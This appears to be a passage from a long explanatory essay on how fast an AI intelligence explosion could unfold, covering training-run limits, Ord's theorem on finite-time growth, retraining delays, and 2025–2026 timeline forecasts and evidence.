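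Both thresholds fall with the square of the time available. Halving the time halves the number of updates, and so the number of tokens. A well-balanced model for half the tokens has half the parameters, so training it takes a quarter of the computation. A nine-day run could therefore use about 2 × 10^26 operations efficiently, roughly the size of the largest run at the time, though it would need ten times as many chips as a 90-day run of the same size.

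The thresholds also rise with the square of the batch size, so replacing 4 million tokens with the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues measured raises both thresholds about 18-fold. Under the most optimistic published rule for how batches grow, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the chips could stay busy up to 3 × 10^33 operations. They stress that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

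### Long tasks give slow lessons

Reinforcement learning is harder to hurry when the tasks are long. In pre-training, every token of text comes with the right answer, which is the token that follows it. In reinforcement learning, a model might work for ten hours on a piece of software before a checker passes or fails the result. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

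−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Ten hours of work then yields less than a hundredth of a bit per hour.

A company can run a million attempts at once, but it still has to wait ten hours for the verdicts. If every update uses fresh attempts by the latest version of the model, the company can make only 216 updates in three months. Copies of the model could start new attempts without waiting for the last update, but the company would then be training the model on the behaviour of an older version.

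McCandlish and colleagues predicted that complex reinforcement-learning tasks would have especially noisy updates. Chance affects the results, and it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions caused them. Noisier updates make larger batches worthwhile, so running many copies helps more here than in pre-training. The extra copies make up for how little the model learns from each attempt, but they don't make an attempt any shorter.

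The waiting time depends on how long the AI takes, which may be far less than a person would need. If the model finished the same software in an hour, it could be updated 2,160 times in three months. Checking the work at several points would also help, provided someone can tell a good half-finished program from a bad one. Neither faster work nor earlier checks would help much when the delay comes from a process in the outside world, such as a drug trial.

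### Growth in steps

The growth models behind the returns parameter r treat improvement as continuous. When r is above 1, capability in these models reaches infinity on a particular date. Few researchers think this would happen, but the equations still influence how sudden people expect an explosion to be. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what changes if improvement comes in steps, since an AI system can't use its successor's abilities until it exists.

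Suppose capability starts at 1 and each six-month cycle adds the square of the current level. If growth at that rate were continuous, capability would reach infinity after exactly six months. In six-month steps, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million over two and a half years. This is much faster than exponential growth, because each cycle multiplies capability by a larger factor than the one before. But capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles, each with a finite gain, can finish by any given date.

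Infinite growth by a fixed date requires infinitely many cycles before that date. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold.

1. The generation times, or lengths of the cycles, add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet it, because they never total more than two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year don't, because although they shrink towards zero, their total grows without limit.
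2. Capability eventually passes every level if the cycles continue for ever. Ord calls this the *boundlessness condition*. The gains can even shrink, as long as their total has no limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a system whose nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies its capability A by 2^A. Its capability remains finite at every finite time. A second system adds only 1/n to its capability in its nth cycle, but that cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, and its capability reaches infinity in finite time.

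That example also shows that the theorem is a poor guide to danger, because anyone living through both cases would find the first far more explosive. If the first system starts at 1, its capability is a number with 620 digits after four cycles, which take just over two units of time. The second system needs more than 12,000 cycles to gain 10 points and reaches infinity only after about 100 units of time.

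The theorem is more useful as a check on forecasts that rely on ever-shorter steps. Solomonoff, who also devised the ideal predictor, made one in 1985. If AI researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years, they would work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast requires chip factories to produce each new generation of chips within days, then within seconds.

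Shrinking doubling times don't show that the cycles are shrinking, because one cycle can contain many doublings. Measurements of r can't settle the matter either, because they describe returns only over the range researchers have observed, while Ord's conditions depend on everything that happens afterwards. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

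### Why there is probably a shortest cycle

Ord thinks the time between generations is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can improve itself through many loops of very different lengths. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and designing a better pre-training method takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops also advance. He thinks AI could greatly shorten each loop before it reaches a minimum length.

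Once cycles reach their minimum length, growth would be exponential if each cycle multiplied capability by the same factor. Ord finds this quite plausible and describes four phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve. As AI takes over the research, cycles get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than in the first phase. Finally, it levels off as the system approaches a limit, which might come from its hardware, its kind of algorithm or a lack of training data for certain skills.

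The third phase depends on each cycle's gain staying proportional to the level already reached. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the factor by which each cycle multiplies that level kept rising, growth would remain faster than exponential.

For example, let capability double in every cycle, and let the cycles take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. They total

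6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months,

so capability grows without bound as the first year ends. If no cycle can take less than a month, the cycles take 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1 months, and so on. Four of them finish within 12 months, which makes capability 16 times its starting level. Another 12 finish during the second year, for a total of 2^16, or about 65,000 times.

| Shortest possible cycle | Capability after 12 months | Capability after 24 months |
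|---|---|---|
| 6 months (cycles never shorten) | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 8 times | 128 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 65,536 times |
| A quarter of a month | 64 times | 1.8 × 10^16 times |
| None | Unbounded | n/a |

In this example, the length of the shortest cycle makes a modest difference in the first year and an enormous one in the second. Ord doesn't estimate that length. Delays between chips alone wouldn't prevent very short cycles, because a company with enough chips could still train a model of today's size in hours. The minimum is more likely to depend on a fixed stock of chips, reinforcement learning on long tasks and experiments that can't be rushed.

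The capability scale in the example is arbitrary, so a system that scores 65,000 times as high isn't 65,000 times as intelligent in any ordinary sense. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Counting doublings would likewise turn 65,536 into 16 points, and the fast exponential into steady progress of one point a month.

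Infinite growth remains infinite on a logarithmic scale, but it can become finite on other scales. For example, if the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite, its accuracy has only reached 100%. METR's task lengths have a similar weakness, because a system could complete every task of the kind METR tests and still learn too slowly from new experience.

### Ways to shorten training

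Eth and Davidson accept that long training runs could slow an explosion, but doubt that they would prevent one. Companies can improve an existing model without a new training run by writing better scaffolding and instructions, or by giving it a short period of extra training. They might also find new ways to modify parts of a finished network, and GPT-6 Astra's direct edits to a small model are an early example. Ord would reply that such improvements soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

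Companies could also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could train three times faster and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. It would have a strong reason to train faster, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready.

If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, then all the runs together take at most

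2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 months.

If each cycle takes 75% as long as the one before, their total length approaches eight months. Eth and Davidson add that gains used for speed aren't available for capability, so progress has to be fast enough to support both.

Davidson's rough estimate, published by Forethought, is that retraining would make acceleration take about 20% longer. His best guess is that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Halving the training time would require one more doubling of efficiency, for a total of six. In a more extreme scenario, where a single doubling of software doubles the pace, retraining has a much larger effect because it raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

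That calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which training still takes 100 days when AI takes over the research. With one set of assumptions, the explosion then took 16 months instead of five. With a first run of 30 days, the explosion took ten months. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins, unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

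In those models, an explosion finishes when capability becomes infinite, which can't happen if cycles have a minimum length. So the figures are more useful as estimates of how much retraining slows the early part of an explosion. Davidson also assumes that companies can keep spreading training across enough chips, and he warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't.

Whether an algorithm shortens training also depends on what it saves. Learning from fewer tokens usually means fewer updates. An algorithm that only reduces the computation in each update leaves the number of updates unchanged, so it saves time only until delays between chips limit the speed of each update. Some ways of saving data make training longer, such as Mandal and colleagues' repeated passes through the same text. With a fixed number of chips, a company short of data might therefore have to accept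 longer cycles until it found a better method.

### What would still be possible with a shortest cycle?

Superintelligence requires only finite capability, so it takes a finite number of cycles. Suppose it were ten doublings away (an invented figure) on the scale in the example. With no minimum cycle length, the tenth cycle would finish just before the end of the first year. With a one-month minimum it would finish after 17.5 months, and with a three-month minimum after 33 months.

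A minimum cycle length also doesn't limit how much a system can improve in each cycle. If cycles stayed long while AI did far more research in each, every new model would be a bigger jump from the last. Ord warns that society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Ord thinks that could be dangerously fast, because safety research and public decisions might not speed up to match.

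## What do the arguments imply for when superintelligence arrives?

A minimum cycle time slows progress only once AI is doing much of the research. Other limits on learning speed apply earlier or later, so the arrival of superintelligence involves three dates: when AI automates AI research, when it becomes superintelligent at that research, and when it becomes superintelligent across most domains, which is superintelligence in the full sense. Davidson describes similar stages in his article for Forethought, in which companies scale up present methods until AI matches people at AI research, a software intelligence explosion follows, and AI then learns thousands of other occupations.

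A delay in automating AI research pushes back every later milestone, while a delay after that lengthens the takeoff. Suppose AI automates AI research in January 2029, becomes superintelligent at it a year later, and masters most other work a year after that (these dates are invented). If a shortage of data doubled the length of the explosion from one year to two, broad superintelligence would arrive in January 2032 instead of January 2031. If companies instead needed three extra years to gather the data for automating research, broad superintelligence would arrive in January 2034, but the takeoff would still last two years. The arrival date therefore depends on more than whether data shortages could stop an explosion, since the longest delay could come before one starts.

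### Which limits delay which date?

Automating AI research depends on data about AI research, especially scarce records of how good researchers choose what to try. Davidson thinks this could delay the first date significantly, though he has studied that period less than the later ones. He adds that companies already gain less from larger pre-training runs because the quantity and quality of text are limited. He argues that more good text would have sped up progress in 2025, but that new methods such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. A forecast based only on the supply of text would therefore have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

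Between the first date and the second, the main limits are the work of producing training data better than any human example, the lack of material about newly invented techniques, and the time it takes to train each new system. Data from hospitals and factories hardly matters in this period, because AI can improve AI without it.

Both that data and sample efficiency matter for the third date. A system that learned a job from as little practice as a person needs could start on every occupation at once. In the essay that Grilo reposted, Patel quotes Byrnes's answer to people who expect the economy to absorb AI slowly. Byrnes says that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, and that human-level AI will be able to do the same. This comparison supports an early third date only if the system learns as people do.

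In practice the periods overlap. Companies already collect data from lawyers and bankers, so some of the work needed to reach the third date has started before the first.

### How long a delay does each position imply?

| Position | Assumption about learning | Implied delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Data shortages handicap every step of the explosion about equally, and the explosion produces a learner as efficient as a person | The explosion takes at most about twice as long, and AI learns most work in competitive industries within another year | Forethought |
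| Reed | AI has to practise most skills in the world, and each attempt to collect the data brings new problems | The takeoff lasts several years longer | Transformer |
| Patel | Most jobs require learning on the job, and AI will acquire that ability gradually | Human-level continual learning takes 5 to 10 years from December 2025, with very rapid change once AI has it | Grilo |
| Byrnes | Language models won't become superintelligent, but a brain-like method would | An unknown wait for the method, then an abrupt jump | *Foom & Doom 1* |

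Davidson and Reed could agree on the first date and still disagree by years about the third. Patel disagrees with the optimists at an earlier point. He doubts that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could find the learning algorithm that people have failed to find for most of a century. He compares the plan to a shop that loses money on every sale but expects to make it up in volume.

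Patel still expects what he calls actual AGI within a decade or two of December 2025, or between about 2035 and 2045. By this he means billions of human-like minds that can copy and merge what they learn. He doesn't expect one company to pull far ahead, because he thinks continual learning will improve in stages and rivals will quickly copy each advance.

Byrnes's position is the hardest to turn into a date, because his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years of further research starts when a brain-like method begins to look relevant, and nobody knows when that will be. Slow progress with language models would be weak evidence either way about how soon his scenario might happen.

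A delay of several years is also no larger than the changes forecasters make to their own estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2029 between January and August 2025. He later moved it earlier again. Even if everyone accepted Reed's argument, the third date would still be very uncertain because the first is uncertain.

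### When learning from less data saves no time

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI timelines, argues that a method that needs less data might not bring these dates forward. Training an autonomous AI researcher with such a method could still take an enormous amount of computation. Anyone with that much computation might already be able to train an equally good researcher with the usual methods, which need more data. In that case, discovering the new method would not change when AI automates AI research.

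For example, suppose the usual method needs 10^28 arithmetic operations and 100 trillion tokens, while a new one needs only a trillion tokens but 3 × 10^28 operations. A company can afford 10^27 operations today and three times as much each year. (All these figures are invented.) It can afford the usual method after

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

and the new one after 3.1 years. If the company has 100 trillion good tokens, the new method makes no difference to the date. If it has only 30 trillion, the usual method won't work, and the new one gets it there after 3.1 years. The new method would also bring the date forward if it needed less computation than the usual one, however much text the company had.

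Some existing methods use more computation to make up for having less data. Mandal and colleagues, for example, trained repeatedly on a small collection of text. Nesov suspects that the first big improvements in sample efficiency will come from methods like these, with diminishing returns from repeating the same text.

Many other improvements would save both data and compute, because a system that learns from fewer tokens usually has fewer tokens to process. Byrnes expects his brain-like method to need very little of either. Nesov's argument also assumes that data isn't about to run out. He made it when the largest training runs cost about $100 million, and he thought that existing text, used repeatedly, would be enough for runs costing up to about $100 billion. That estimate covers ordinary text, not records of research judgement, which a company can't obtain by training on web text again.

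His point applies only while people still lead the research, so it has little bearing on the third date. More computation can't replace a customer's reaction to a product that nobody has sold yet, so a learner that needed fewer such reactions would save significant time.

### What do the leading forecasts assume?

The AI Futures Project's model does not include sample efficiency or data as separate inputs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the group acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes data progress will be proportional to algorithmic progress. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if synthetic data proves hard to rely on, and he adjusts his own forecast accordingly.

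The model's main quantity is effective computation, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in software. As effective computation grows, AI systems do more of the research, and software improves faster. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate its date in three ways: by extrapolating METR's task lengths, AI companies' revenue, or *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

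They trust the uplift method most. In its simplest version, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to about May 2028. The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which is roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff imply after a correction for one unusually strong model, would shorten the wait to 15 months. With a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months. None of these figures depends directly on how much data AI needs.

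Learning speed affects the takeoff forecast indirectly, through research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. The model has a parameter for how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective computation grows. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, replacing only Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's lengthened the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. If slow, ambiguous research results made taste hard to learn, the effect would be much like lowering this parameter.

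The takeoff in this model doesn't need a self-sustaining software explosion, because the model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which speeds up the takeoff. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's median estimates, better research taste alone wasn't enough to sustain such an explosion. Once AI had automated research, each doubling of its effect on the pace of research took 20% longer than the last. The AI Futures Project reports that successive doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations.

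The August version also simulates the leading company's training run, because software improvements have no effect until a company has trained a system that uses them. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also allows for steps that nobody has thought to model. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts.

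| Milestone | Definition | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (April 2026) | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 | Unclear at the time |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (August 2026) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo: before early 2029 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
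| AGI (April–May 2026 survey) | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts: 2050. Superforecasters: 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The Automated Coder dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August date is based on a reader's remark that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. The group's timelines shortened only slightly between April and August.

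None of the dates in the table is for superintelligence, which has to far exceed the best experts, not just match them. Adding the model's one-year takeoff to Kokotajlo's April median for an Automated Coder would put superintelligence in about mid-2029, though medians don't strictly add.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), relies on panelists' own judgements rather than a formula with sample efficiency and data as inputs. (Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at forecasting.) Panelists could still take both factors into account, and the institute also asked them what would enable or block AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

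Kokotajlo's date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's, even though his standard, matching top experts, is higher than theirs, beating a 90th-percentile professional. Differences in definition therefore can't explain the gap. Some of it may come from his assumption that nobody slows AI down, but most of it looks like disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress, which favours somewhat earlier dates.

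### What has happened in 2026?

In *Import AI 455* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He bases this partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. At a 50% success rate, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. Clark cites the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks it isn't unreasonable to expect 100 hours by the end of the year. That would take three more doublings, or about a year at the recent pace of one every four months.

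Measuring those doublings is becoming difficult. METR said in May that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and building longer tasks and timing people on them costs more. Kokotajlo also points out that the people timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on short ones, and that METR's curve-fitting method can lower a model's score when the model gets better at some tasks.

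It is also unclear what task length would amount to automated coding. In April, Kokotajlo was impressed by Opus 4.6 and cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80% success rate. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

Developers report that AI is doing more of their AI research, especially where a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. AI systems did less well at giving small models the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Models trained by the best AI systems scored 25–28%, compared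 with 51% for versions trained by human teams.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. The term refers to a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, which is some way short of automating research.

Estimates of how much AI speeds people up vary widely. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of 4 times for coding. Greenblatt privately put the speedup for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7 times. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

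AI progress as a whole hasn't shown a sustained doubling of its pace since AI took on this work. Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The pace did nearly double in 2024, before AI contributed much to research. Kokotajlo's favoured explanation is that companies began scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same rate once it uses most of their training computation.

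The steady pace isn't good evidence against an explosion. If research labour and computation contribute equally to software progress, as Davidson assumes in his rough estimate, then 1.7 times as much labour multiplies the pace of progress by the square root of 1.7, a gain of about 30%. A gain of that size is easy to miss in a noisy index. Davidson expects progress to become about three times as fast only around the time AI matches human researchers.

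### Which observations would tell the positions apart?

Most of the evidence from 2026 fits all four positions. Davidson expects models to complete longer tasks on the way to automated research, but Reed can explain this progress by how much coding practice companies have given their models. It also fits Patel's view that AI becomes impressive faster than it becomes useful. Byrnes can accept all of these results and still expect language models to stop short of superintelligence.

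Growing revenue is just as ambiguous. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel takes it as evidence that training AI on common tasks is very valuable, even if the AI learns far less efficiently than a person. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work.

Patel thinks the companies' own spending is more revealing. If they expected a human-like learner soon, they wouldn't need to pay experts to teach models one program after another. An AI researcher also doesn't need to know how to make a consultant's slides. But a company might buy this training data because customers will pay for the result this year, whatever the company expects to happen in 2029. If companies stopped buying such data while their models kept improving at new jobs, that would be much stronger evidence, in Davidson's favour.

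Measuring learning directly would be a better test. Researchers could give successive models a job that no company had trained them for, then record how performance rises with each hour of practice. Kokotajlo says a similar measurement, of how AI performance improves with time spent on a task and how much this differs from the human pattern, could change his forecast a lot in either direction. If each generation learned much faster than the last, that would support Davidson's expectation of an efficient learner. If new models started each job at a higher level but learned no faster from practice, Reed's and Patel's longer timelines would look more likely.

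Kokotajlo concedes that continual learning and data efficiency are the most plausible limits of present methods, but he isn't sure that AI needs human-level ability at either to speed up AI research dramatically. Learning from a fleet of deployed systems might make up for poor data efficiency, and regular updates might make up for the lack of continual learning. If AI automated research without becoming a more efficient learner, that would be evidence for his view and against Patel's doubts about automated researchers. It wouldn't affect Reed's view of the third date, which concerns what happens outside AI research.

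Research taste is another useful test, because a shortage of data should hurt it more than it hurts coding. Halstead cites preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research, unpublished when he wrote, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. The tasks had verifiable answers. Similar results on open-ended projects would make an early first date more likely.

After AI automates AI research, the pace of progress would help test these arguments. If it tripled and kept rising, a constant handicap like Davidson's would fit well. If it tripled and then fell back, the cause could be a growing shortage of data or a shortage of chips, and researchers would have to check whether extra data or extra computation restored the pace. Settling the dispute with Reed would require evidence from other occupations, such as how many months of practice a system took to run a factory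 competently.

Byrnes's view is the hardest to test in advance. A language model that became superintelligent without a brain-like method would refute it, but another year of ordinary progress would be weak evidence for or against it.

Even forecasters who share a model can struggle to say what would settle their disagreements. After the August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates hadn't converged as Kokotajlo's date approached, and asked which milestones would resolve the disagreement. One of the forecasters replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst" and that the forecasters should discuss it more.
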